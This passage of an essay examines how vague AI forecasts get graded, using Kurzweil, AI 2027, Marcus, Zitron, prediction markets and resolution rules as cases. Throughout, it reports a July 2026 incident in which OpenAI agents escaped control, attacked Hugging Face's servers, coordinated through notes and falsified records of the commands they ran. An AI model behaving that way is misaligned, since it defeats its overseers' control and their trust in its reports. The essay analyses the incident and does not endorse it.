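Near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but by chance did not, can mislead people in the opposite direction. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that people who knew of earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who did not. The hazard felt less dangerous to them, even though only luck had prevented the harm.

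In later experiments on hazards such as hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that the effect depends on how people interpret a near miss. People took fewer precautions afterwards if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and more if they saw it as one that almost occurred.

The July 2026 incident can be described in both ways. "Nobody died, and OpenAI shut the agents down" can reassure people, while "hundreds of agents attacked another company and nobody stopped them for days" can alarm them. Neither description shows how close the event came to something much worse. That depends on what the agents would have done with more ability or more time, which was outside the scope of the METR review. A grader should therefore be wary of treating the lack of deaths as proof of safety or calling the incident a near miss for human extinction,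 since both judgments assume they know what the agents would have done.

### How experts explain a failed prediction

People can also defend a prediction that plainly failed. Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades and asked many of them to explain their misses. They often replied that the predicted event almost happened, that it would happen eventually, or that the conditions for the prediction had never been met. In a 1998 paper subtitled "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right", he reported that experts welcomed the argument that events nearly went the other way when it rescued their forecast, but rejected the same kind of argument when it threatened their view of history. This was especially true of experts with a strong preference for simple and settled answers.

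Both camps in the AI debate can use all three defences, as these invented examples show.

| Defence | Warner, after a year without a disaster | Sceptic, after an incident they had ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| It almost went my way | "One more mistake and the agents would have spread everywhere." | "One closed connection and nothing would have happened." |
| Only the timing was off | "It will come in 2028 instead." | "This came early, but the serious abilities are still decades away." |
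| The conditions were not met | "I meant unless companies took more care, and they did." | "I meant properly configured systems, and this one wasn't." |

Any of these statements might be true. The last one is well supported in the case of Hugging Face, since the safeguards really were off. But a condition counts only if it was part of the original claim. The incident doesn't count against a sceptic who wrote in 2025 that agents would behave *under normal safeguards*, but a sceptic who wrote that agents would never attack a stranger's servers can't add that condition now. Likewise, a warner whose forecast didn't include a condition about what companies would do can't add one afterwards.

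A grader can also ask whether the speaker would accept the argument in reverse. If a failed warning can be excused because the event almost happened, then a successful warning should get less credit when the event almost didn't happen.

### Writing down what was surprising

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators who worked at OpenAI, later published a list of five things she had badly misjudged at the start of the inquiry. She had expected only a handful of agents, suspected that reports of agents leaving notes for one another were a misunderstanding, and believed the story about stolen answer keys.

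The fourth surprise was that agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group learn something. The fifth was how hard they worked to falsify records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent pretended to run one command but ran another.

A list like this counters hindsight bias because it records what Cotra didn't know, which people usually forget once they learn the outcome. It is also more believable than a claim of foresight, since someone who works on AI risk has more to gain from seeming to have expected everything. But Cotra wrote it after the investigation, so it too relies on memory, and it gives no probabilities. For the last two items, Cotra doesn't clearly state the earlier expectation. The list also starts from a view formed after the first news reports, so it can't show whether Cotra would have predicted the attack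 in June. A sealed note from the first day of the inquiry would have been stronger evidence and taken perhaps ten minutes to write.

In an anonymous forum post, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a former doubter makes a similar admission. The writer remembers scoffing at the idea that an AI might decide during a lab evaluation to copy itself out: "What a ridiculous notion!" After July, the writer thinks it was wrong to dismiss such fears, and adds that much of this had been obvious to many people in AI safety beforehand. That may be true of some of them, but we would also expect the writer to think so based on Fischhoff's third experiment, because people who know an outcome overestimate how well others foresaw it. The scenario the writer mocked still hasn't quite happened, since the July agents left the test without copying themselves out of OpenAI.

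### Which remedies work?

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at the field. Choosing expert graders is not a reliable protection either. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with a task, but Guilbault and colleagues, with more studies of expertise and a stricter definition, found no relation. Roese and Vohs suggest that experts do better where they get frequent, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do, but experts on AI catastrophe get almost none.

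Written forecasts, the most obvious remedy, help only if somebody looks them up. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecast before Nixon's trips what they would have said. These students showed about as much bias as those who had written down numbers, so committing to a number doesn't seem to protect memory. A vague written warning offers only partial protection, because knowing the outcome can change how a grader reads a word like "could".

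Another way to reduce hindsight bias is to make graders explain how things might have turned out differently. In one study described by Roese and Vohs, physicians learned a patient's symptoms and then the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason each competing diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias, but still some. Roese and Vohs call this approach consistently effective.

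Guilbault and colleagues found less encouraging results. Studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects than other studies. Both conclusions can be right if some methods work and others don't, since Guilbault and colleagues compared whole groups of studies that also differed in other ways. The physicians' experiment tests this particular method more directly, and a grader can try the method with very little effort.

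Two or three alternative outcomes are enough, because people who struggle to think of ten may decide that the real outcome was bound to happen. It also helps to avoid alternatives that depend on one satisfying cause. "If only OpenAI had cut the connection, there would have been no attack" describes a different outcome, but it also explains the real one so neatly that the attack may seem more inevitable. It would be better to describe one plausible July in which the same agents, with the same connection, kept to their tasks, and another in which they did much more damage.

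Grading soon after an incident should also help, since Roese and Vohs report that the bias grows with time. But the first accounts of what happened in July were wrong about the agents' goals, and a judgement made that week would have repeated the error. Graders could record a dated judgement early, revise it openly as facts come in, and keep both versions.

Hiding the author's name from graders should make it harder for them to favour an ally or punish an opponent, at least when the wording isn't famous enough to identify the author. But it can't remove hindsight bias. Fischhoff's students had no stake in the Gurkha war and no author to favour, and knowing the outcome still changed their answers.

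Hiding the outcome from graders is more promising. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that people's estimates came down again when they were asked to judge from foresight after first judging from hindsight, so the damage is partly reversible. But it is safer to use graders who never knew the outcome. Nearly everyone who follows AI knows about the Hugging Face attack, but many careful readers outside the field don't know its details. They could read an old warning alongside four short descriptions of incidents, one real and three invented, and say which ones the warning covers. If they pick the real incident no more often than the invented ones, the apparent match comes largely from hindsight.

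## How have loosely worded AI predictions been graded so far?

Scores for the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions have ranged from 7 to 94 percent, even though everyone who graded them knew how things had turned out. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world he expected in 2009, 2019 and later. He counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct, and 127 of 147 on a longer list.

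Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade Ray Kurzweil's predictions as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he reports that 42 percent of their verdicts were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through Youtopia, a website that awarded points for good works, the figures were 30 and 57 percent. The programmer Dan Luu later graded a Wikipedia list of predictions that a popular article had cited as evidence that Kurzweil was 86 percent accurate, and put the figure at 7 percent.

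| Grader | Material | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 predictions | 94% |
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong, alone | 10 statements chosen at random | 50% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | the same book's predictions for 2009 | 30% |
| Luu | the Wikipedia list | 7% |

Lenient grading clearly explains some of the gap, but not all of it, because the lists differ. Kurzweil's 127 successes include 12 that were only "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without them, his score on that list falls from 86 to 78 percent.

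### Where one prediction ends and the next begins

Before a book's predictions can be graded, someone has to divide it into separate statements. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's team worked with 172 statements, and each volunteer went through them in a different random order. Eighteen people offered to help, but only nine provided assessments.

How a passage is divided into predictions affects its score. Kurzweil wrote that "intelligent roads" would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, but noted that the second was only trivially true. The passage scores 50 percent if it is counted as two predictions and zero if it is counted as one prediction about intelligent roads.

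Another reader noticed that a forecaster can inflate a score by counting successes separately but grouping failures together. Suppose a passage makes four statements, and the last three can be true only if the first is. The forecaster may be tempted to count four successes if all of them come true, but only one mistake if the first fails. A forecaster who gets one such passage right and another wrong would then score 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. Counting every statement in both passages gives 4 out of 8, or 50 percent.

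Ordinary words can make predictions hard to grade too. "Computers are embedded in clothing" could mean all computers, most of them, or at least one. A reader suggested that Kurzweil called a technology "common" once it was on sale, however expensive, while the volunteers expected to see it around them.

### How far 34 graders agreed

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, this time divided into 105 statements. Thirty-four people made 3,078 judgements. About half were "false", and another 15 percent were "weakly false". Roughly a quarter were true or weakly true, and about 10 percent were "cannot decide", about the same share as for his 2009 predictions.

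Armstrong used the standard deviation to measure how much the 34 graders disagreed. On this scale it is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, 1.4 if the answers are spread evenly over all five options, and 2 if half the graders say "true" and half say "false". The average across the 105 statements was 0.97, about what you would get if half the graders said "false" and the other half couldn't decide.

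Armstrong calls this a medium tendency to agree. If the graders had given the same mix of verdicts at random, the spread would have been about 1.5, so they were certainly responding to the statements. But a rough calculation from the totals suggests that at least two fifths of the variation in verdicts (measured by squared deviations) came from graders disagreeing about the same statement. One grader's verdict is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a particular prediction was right, even if the average of all 34 graders is fairly stable.

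All 34 graders agreed on only five statements, and they marked all five false. Most of these concerned virtual reality, for example that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. The graders disagreed most about whether computing was "everywhere", so that a student without a computer was "rarely an issue". The second most disputed claim was that electronic devices had "fully replaced" spinning disks. The graders seem to have disagreed over words of degree, such as "rarely" and "fully", since the facts about disks and students' computers weren't especially obscure.

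Graders most often chose "cannot decide" for the statement that it was "now fully recognized" that the brain has many specialised regions. A reader pointed out that scientists had known this for at least a century, so it was hardly a prediction. Graders rated "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue" as the most accurate statement. Armstrong defends it by arguing that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, but it still earned as much credit as a correct prediction about a new technology would have.

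Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. A reader noted that both predictions came true in 2020, because of the pandemic rather than advances in technology. They still counted as false because Armstrong had told the volunteers to judge 2019. A more generous grader could have called them a year late, but that would have given Kurzweil credit for an outcome with the wrong cause.

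### What to do with predictions that are still open

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is much more specific than Kurzweil's book. It describes AI progress month by month until AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project graded the first year of its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated how fast each measurable quantity had moved compared with the scenario, and concluded that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

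That figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors thought a plain average would give computing too much weight, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. Their reason for preferring the lower figure is sensible, they published both averages, and choosing the less flattering one counts in their favour.

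One item was harder to grade because the scenario's published graph of how long a coding task AI could complete was drawn incorrectly. Progress was at 0.66 of the predicted pace when measured against the graph, but at 1.04 when measured against the model the graph was supposed to show. A grader has to decide whether to use the published forecast or the intended one.

Progress on another item, how much AI speeds up AI research, looked slow mainly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of the starting point. A reader complained that there were hardly any reliable measurements, and that one model's documentation reported speed-ups from 30 to 700 percent. The AI Futures Project replied that it also wanted better estimates. Precise wording doesn't make a prediction much easier to grade if nobody measures the quantity it predicts.

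An independent tracker follows 53 claims from the same scenario. About a year after publication, it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as "not yet testable". The person who runs it counts the first three groups as going as predicted and reports a total of 27, or 51 percent. This result depends heavily on the 22 claims in the last two groups.

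| Treatment of the 22 open claims | Sum | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as not right | 27 of 53 | 51% |
| Leave out the 9 "not yet testable" | 27 of 44 | 61% |
| Leave out the 9 and give "emerging" half credit | 33.5 of 44 | 76% |
| Leave out all 22 | 27 of 31 | 87% |
| Leave out the 9 and count "emerging" as right | 40 of 44 | 91% |

From the same spreadsheet, a supporter could honestly report 87 percent, and a critic could reply that only the 14 confirmed claims, or 26 percent, have come true. The tracker's own figure is a cautious choice among these, but its categories are lenient, because the worst mark a claim can get is "behind" and none can be marked "wrong". That makes some sense before the predicted dates, since an event can happen early but a prediction that it will happen can't fail until the deadline passes. For the same reason, a tally taken halfway through will tend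 to favor a forecaster who predicts that things will happen.

### Half credit

Once the deadline has passed, the awkward cases are predictions that came partly true. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and its authors grade them publicly a year later. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses since 2018. Only 48 percent were full hits. With half credit for the partial ones, the score becomes

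(33 + 13 × 0.5) / 69 = 57 percent.

Giving partial successes full credit would give 67 percent. The choice matters little for most years, because only 8 of the 59 predictions made from 2018 to 2024 were partly right. But of the 10 predictions made in 2025, 2 were hits, 5 were partly right and 3 were misses, so that year's score is 20, 45 or 70 percent, depending on whether a partial success counts as a miss, half a hit or a full hit. Ten predictions are too few to tell whether the authors' forecasts had become harder to judge or their grading more lenient. The authors advise readers to be suspicious of partial verdicts, and they give a reason for each one.

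They define a partial success as a prediction that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition". This covers predictions that got the event right but its size wrong, got the trend right but named the wrong company, or named a threshold that was nearly reached. Each gets half credit, scored as an outcome of 0.5.

This definition does little harm when the prediction is about a company's market value, but it would work badly for warnings of catastrophe, where size matters most. The Hugging Face break-in was the right kind of event at the wrong size for almost any warning about AI escaping control, including a warning that AI would kill a billion people. Each of those warnings would earn half a point, however extreme it was.

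### The letter and the spirit

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July incident, made ten forecasts in January 2026 about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. They came in five pairs, each with an easier task she gave about an 80 percent chance and a harder one she gave about 20 percent. She reviewed them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from the AI models Fable, from Anthropic, and Sol, from OpenAI.

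Some forecasts were easy to grade. One of those given an 80 percent chance had come true when AI systems solved every problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. Nobody had seen an AI organise a wedding for 100 guests, an event given a 20 percent chance.

The hardest case was Cotra's forecast of a 20 percent chance that AI would be able to write, from scratch, a paper that could appear in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, and Cotra was ready to say that AI had met the milestone. Then several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper on their own. Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she wrote "write a paper", so she concluded that AI had met the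 milestone in spirit, though the wording left it ambiguous.

Because Cotra gave probabilities, we can calculate how much her score depends on whether the milestone is graded by its literal wording or its intended meaning. A 20 percent forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. The generous reading of the milestone therefore made her score on that question much worse. But it also supported her broader view that AI is advancing quickly, so she may have had something to gain from it. A forecaster's memory of what they meant is useful evidence about a vague sentence, but hindsight can alter it.

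The other disputed forecast was that AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Fable thought this had probably happened without anyone publicising it, while Sol thought it probably hadn't happened yet. Cotra leaned towards Sol but left the question unclear. The models also disagreed at first about whether AI could make a coherent four-minute film from a short prompt. Fable said yes, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Fable was more lenient in both disagreements, but two cases are too few to show a general tendency.

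If Cotra's probabilities were right, about five of the ten milestones should be reached by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). On a strict count, three had been reached by mid-August. Counting the mathematics milestone as met in spirit makes four, and also counting the party milestone makes five. With several months left, the strict count is consistent with her probabilities being about right, while the generous count suggests that AI was progressing faster than she had expected. Cotra thought it was progressing 30 to 50 percent faster.

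### Grading the sceptics

AI skeptics also make loosely worded predictions, and grading them raises the same problems. The largest attempt to grade them covers Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's AI. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt (2026) used AI models to extract 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and compare them with the evidence as of March 2, 2026.

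The favourable headline applies only "among claims where the evidence is checkable". Leaving out the rest is reasonable, but then any number of safe statements can raise the score without sweeping, undated predictions counting against it. In a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, critics found plenty of safe statements among those marked "supported". One was that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Another was Marcus's remark that he "didn't see" any vision at a Tesla robot presentation, which is an opinion.

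No human checked the verdicts. Claude produced one set, recording a verdict for each claim but no reasons or sources. ChatGPT produced a second set by comparing 164 broad themes with AI companies' own documentation. Davegoldblatt says the two sets agreed on the clearest groups of claims and differed on borderline ones, and accepts that the result is closer to a first draft than a final judgement.

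The grades varied by subject. Of 120 claims about AI "hallucinations", or made-up facts, the models marked 57 percent as supported. Of 63 claims about an AI financial bubble, they marked 41 percent as contradicted. Davegoldblatt reports that Marcus does best on specific technical faults and worst on the claim that deep learning, the method behind current AI, is "hitting a wall". A simple count of claims hides these differences because it gives a remark about one chatbot's mistake the same weight as a forecast about the whole field.

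By contrast, Luu excluded trivial claims in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Zitron is a widely read writer who argues that the AI industry is a bubble. Luu had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions, read the posts behind them, and dropped any that nobody could prove wrong or that were almost certain to be true. Nearly all the rest were wrong. For example, Zitron had called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million.

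Zitron wrote that OpenAI would either collapse within 12 to 24 months or raise a lot more money. A critic on Reddit counted this as a failure because OpenAI didn't collapse, but it was literally correct because OpenAI did raise the money. Luu filtered it out because a company that is losing money must always do one or the other. That decision seems right, but it makes Zitron's record look worse than a literal count would, just as the cat's hand makes Marcus's record look better. Luu is openly scornful of Zitron, so the individual verdicts are worth checking, though Luu's tone doesn't affect the Gemini figure.

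### Turning a prediction round

Marcus says he got all seven of his predictions for 2024 right. At Marcus's request, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, tested this by writing down the opposite of each prediction and judging which version looked truer. Habryka gave him 3.25 out of 7, using fractions for close calls, and added that 4 or even 5 could be defended.

The method makes a grader consider what would make a prediction false. Marcus had predicted seven to ten models as good as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, so any count below seven or above ten would make him wrong. Habryka counted over 20. Marcus replied that only about two such models existed when he wrote, and that people were surprised he expected so many. Both points are fair, and he was right that such models would become widespread, though wrong about the number.

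The test is less decisive when a prediction has more than one opposite. Marcus wrote that 2024 would bring "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". Habryka took the opposite to be "a massive advance occurred", and judged that opposite true because 2024 brought reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Marcus objected that he had named GPT-5 as the measure, and OpenAI didn't release it that year. If the opposite is "OpenAI releases an impressive GPT-5", Marcus was right. He was also taking a risk, because a prediction market in January 2024 put the chance of GPT-5 arriving before 2025 at 76 percent. Giving him that point would raise his score from 46 to 61 percent.

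The phrase "modest lasting corporate adoption" caused a similar dispute. Habryka took its opposite to be adoption that was either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in American history, and he thought the second had plainly happened. Others answered that companies were trying AI out, which isn't the same as lasting adoption, and that a year was too short to tell. Habryka's definition also omits adoption that is fairly fast but not among the fastest, so it isn't a strict opposite.

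So the person who writes the opposite prediction still has a lot of influence over the result. The test is most useful for finding predictions that can't be graded at all. The opposite of "advanced AI could soon cause a catastrophe" is that it couldn't, and neither a partial incident nor a year without incidents shows which is true.

### Which findings recur

Graders agree about concrete failures but disagree about words of degree. Kurzweil's graders were unanimous about virtual touch but not about "everywhere", and Marcus's critics argued over "massive" and "modest". A reader of the *AI 2027* grading objected that the forecast never defined how often "frequently updated" models would change. *2025 in AI predictions*, one person's review of many forecasters, rates as "false" a forecast that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2025. It rates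 Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human as "mostly false", but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction difficult to judge.

Forecasters are often more wrong about the date than the direction, which is how the *State of AI Report* described its own misses. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It counted this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Some readers think Kurzweil was ten years early, or expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Zitron's defenders also say he is early rather than wrong. This excuse is hard to refute because many predictions stay true once they have come true, so a forecaster's score tends to rise the longer one waits to grade it. Zitron wrote that attaching dates "isn't super useful",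 and Luu found that he made fewer dated predictions afterwards.

Forecasters who grade themselves can inflate their scores, but they don't always. Kurzweil and Marcus gave themselves far higher marks than outsiders did. But the AI Futures Project led with a lower figure than a plain average would have given, and Cotra left two forecasts open. These more modest graders also published their reasoning for each item, which let readers recalculate the result, though with so few cases this pattern could be a coincidence.

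None of the exercises establishes what counts as a good score. On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky reviewed predictions by Isaac Asimov and other science fiction writers and found no clear numerical standard for separating a good record from a bad one. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was much better than chance for claims as specific as Kurzweil's, but admitted that this was a subjective impression. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* offered a better comparison. In high school, the reader had marked in the margins of Kurzweil's book which predictions seemed right. If those notes survive, they would show whether Kurzweil was better than an interested teenager at telling which of his predictions would come true.

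Most of these forecasts also came without probabilities, so graders can only calculate a hit rate. That can mislead, because a forecaster who gets three out of ten unlikely events right may know far more than one who gets nine out of ten near-certainties right. The graded forecasts were mostly about products, abilities and money, and the most alarming parts of *AI 2027* are set after the date when its authors graded it.

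## Which rules can settle whether a borderline event counts?

Kurzweil's graders disagreed about words like "everywhere" and "rarely" because nobody had defined them in advance. Forecasting websites try to avoid this problem by writing resolution criteria before anyone makes a forecast. For an AI disaster, the criteria must specify when AI counts as the cause, which harms matter, how much harm is enough, and which sources to trust. Existing questions define the amount of harm fairly well. They are much worse at defining when AI counts as the cause, which is what people disagreed about after the Hugging Face attack.

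### Three questions about AI disasters

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) complains that people with confident opinions about AI tend to state them in ways that nobody can refute. Carlini's remedy was a list of about 30 questions, including how many thousands of deaths, or billions of dollars of damage, an AI system will cause within three days. Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions written by other users, has a copy of this question titled *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*.

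Carlini counts deaths only if the AI is the "primary cause", meaning roughly that it is "legally (or morally) at fault". If a bridge designed by an AI collapses, the deaths count if no human reviewed the design, but not if an engineer reviewed it and signed it off. These examples are easier to apply than the definition. Courts hold people and companies liable, not software, so a strict reading of "legally at fault" would exclude every disaster. Carlini can't have meant that, because deaths caused by self-driving cars also count.

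The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and public accounts describe copied data and stolen credentials but no enormous losses. It therefore belongs in the lowest bracket, under 100 deaths or $100 million in losses, whoever was at fault.

The second question, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, requires $100 million of damage in 2026. Traders gave it a 25 percent chance in May. An AI wrote the description, which defines loss of control as an AI acting in ways its developers didn't intend, evading human oversight, *or* behaving autonomously in harmful ways. The July attack easily meets this definition, since any one of these is enough. It also appears in the kinds of source that the rules accept. The AI Incident Database has an entry for it, and the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes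 the agents as having escaped OpenAI's control. But the damage falls short, so the question resolves no unless someone documents losses above $100 million by December 31.

The third question comes from Metaculus, where people forecast for points instead of betting. The question is whether an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032. Forecasters have put the chance at 80 percent. A disaster counts only if the AI behaved unexpectedly. Disasters that a person ordered don't count, nor do those caused by human negligence, such as failing to monitor the AI properly.

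### When carelessness disqualifies a disaster

The July attack was too small to count under any of the three questions, so nobody needs to argue about its cause. It would have been harder to judge if the agents had behaved the same way but also destroyed $2 billion worth of customers' data. The table adds a fourth question, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which 100 deaths would also satisfy.

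| Question | July 2026 as it happened | Same attack, $2 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini, three days | Lowest bracket | Disputed |
| Manifold, loss of control | No | Probably yes |
| Metaculus, malfunction | No | Probably no |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 deaths | No | Yes |

Metaculus's "probably no" comes from its negligence rule, since OpenAI's system for checking the agents' reasoning wasn't running and staff had dismissed an earlier alert. The fourth question's author took the opposite view of negligence. When a trader raised a case in which people failed to check on an AI although their contract required it, the author replied that it "sounds as a clear YES".

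On Carlini's question, one grader could compare the agents to a self-driving car, since nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Another could compare OpenAI to the engineer who signed off the bridge. The National Interest (2026) supports the second view because "some person dialed down the AI's safety limits for the test" and someone gave the agents a tool that reached the internet. The three-day limit would also be hard to apply. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from July 9 to 13, so some of the damage would fall outside any three-day period.

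A rule that excludes incidents caused by negligence makes sense if the aim is to learn whether AI is dangerous even in careful hands. But under that rule, the common warning that companies will be careless with dangerous systems can never come true. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least a million deaths* goes further and excludes incidents whose operators knew of the risk and ignored it. Someone could then conclude that a real catastrophe didn't count because an engineer had warned the managers in a memo. It would be better to ask two questions, one that ignores fault and one that counts only incidents that happened despite reasonable care, and to publish both answers.

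### How many dollars equal a death?

Thresholds are easier to check than causes, but they differ more than they seem to. Most of these questions set one threshold for deaths and another for financial damage, and meeting either is enough, which implies a dollar figure per death. Carlini's brackets pair 1,000 deaths with $1 billion, or $1 million per death. The Metaculus question and the fourth question both imply $10 million per death. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, which implies $2 billion per death.

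The choice of thresholds affects which disasters count. A train crash that kills 60 people because of faulty AI would meet the institute's threshold but not the Metaculus one. A computer failure that costs $5 billion and kills nobody would meet only the Metaculus threshold. So Metaculus's 80 percent by 2032 and the institute's 62 percent by 2050 are estimates of different risks, and a newspaper that printed them side by side as the chance of "an AI disaster" would mislead its readers.

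Rules with a dollar threshold also need to define which losses count. The $100 million question includes "economic harm from market disruptions", so a fall in share prices after an AI scandal might be enough, while the $1 billion question generally excludes stock market losses.

Two older Metaculus questions have resolved no. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) required that people widely attribute the disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023) left "major" and "in some important way" to the grader. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) By the end, forecasters had given each a chance of 1 percent or less. We can learn little about the wording from these results, because even a vague question is easy to resolve when almost everyone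 expects the same answer.

Narrower categories can be more useful. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* defined several kinds of incident in advance. A "serious" incident required a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage, while a "cybersecurity" incident could be an AI gaining access to protected systems in real use. The July attack came too late for that market, but under the same definitions it would clearly be a cybersecurity incident. It would also be "serious" only if the clean-up cost more than $100,000.

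### The order that came after the release

On June 12, 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It came close to meeting the terms of the Forecasting Research Institute's question about government restrictions, but that question required a restriction on a model's initial release, on safety grounds, and Anthropic had already released both models. The median expert had put the chance of such a restriction at 25 percent by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034.

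There is a reasonable case for counting the order anyway. Many people who read the forecast will want to know whether governments are willing to keep a powerful AI model out of people's hands, and in June one government did so. Those readers may not care much whether it stopped a release or suspended the model soon afterwards, but the score depends heavily on that distinction. An expert who gave 25 percent by 2028 gets a Brier score of 0.56 if the June order counts, but only 0.06 if it doesn't and nothing else happens by then.

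The case for following the wording is stronger, because some forecasters had relied on it. Those who expected a restriction to come late argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may publish it. Counting the June order as a yes would penalize these forecasters for an event that fits their argument very well.

The order is still good evidence that governments will intervene, so the fairest grade is "no" with a note describing the near miss. Even if the timing had been right, graders might have disagreed about whether an export control has "safety grounds".

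Later questions closed some of these gaps. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* covers models before and after release, and names the suspension of Anthropic's models as the kind of event that would count. It counts an order made for any security or safety reason, even if the government withdraws it within 72 hours, but excludes voluntary compliance.

That exclusion soon looked important. OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) collects news reports from late June, including one that President Trump had asked OpenAI to delay releases for security reasons. The request concerned unreleased models, as the institute's question required, but it wasn't a legal order, so it wouldn't count on Manifold. The institute said it would monitor whether the news about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 met the criteria.

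An earlier question did not cover the June order because its period ended too soon. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) concerned restrictions on access to generative AI before 2026. (An API is the connection through which other software uses a model.) Forecasters put the probability at 1.9 percent, and the question closed on December 31, 2025, less than six months before the government acted. They were right about that period, but anyone who took their forecast to mean that such restrictions were far-fetched would have been badly surprised.

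### Who makes the decision?

Someone has to apply the rules, however long they are. In *It's Not on the House*, the law firm Steptoe advises prediction markets to define key terms before trading begins, since the losing side has a motive and an opportunity to contest any term left undefined. The Astral Codex Ten column *Mantic Monday* describes how the two largest markets handle such disputes.

At Kalshi, a staff member decides whether a borderline event counts. The rules for its market on the 2025 Oscars audience relied on the figure published by a major news source. The *New York Times* printed a number within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher, correct number the next day. Kalshi paid out based on the first number. Graders using a similar rule for AI incidents would have relied on the early, mistaken story that the Hugging Face agents were stealing an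 answer key. A rule that waits 90 days for corrections would have little downside.

Polymarket leaves the decision to owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who stake their tokens on an answer. Those on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so each voter tries to guess how the others will vote, and the truth is usually the obvious answer to agree on. The system mostly works, but it failed in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. Traders who had bet on yes called for a vote when few people were taking part and Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended no with two minutes left, saw that it was too late, and switched to yes. The final vote was 99 percent yes, although the apparent agreement had collapsed.

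*Mantic Monday* regards the other disputes as honest disagreements about unclear rules. In January 2026, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president. Polymarket had defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and it resolved its invasion question as no. The result depended on what the US government intended, which outsiders can't observe. Any rule that requires an AI to be "rogue" or "misaligned" has the same problem.

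A rule that names one authoritative source can also fail. A Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on maps from a respected institute. Hours before the deadline, someone there changed the map to show a Russian advance that had not taken place, and Polymarket paid out on yes. For AI incidents, the only detailed source is often the company responsible, which has an interest in the answer. Manifold's question about government orders is safer because it requires reports from two independent outlets if there is no official statement.

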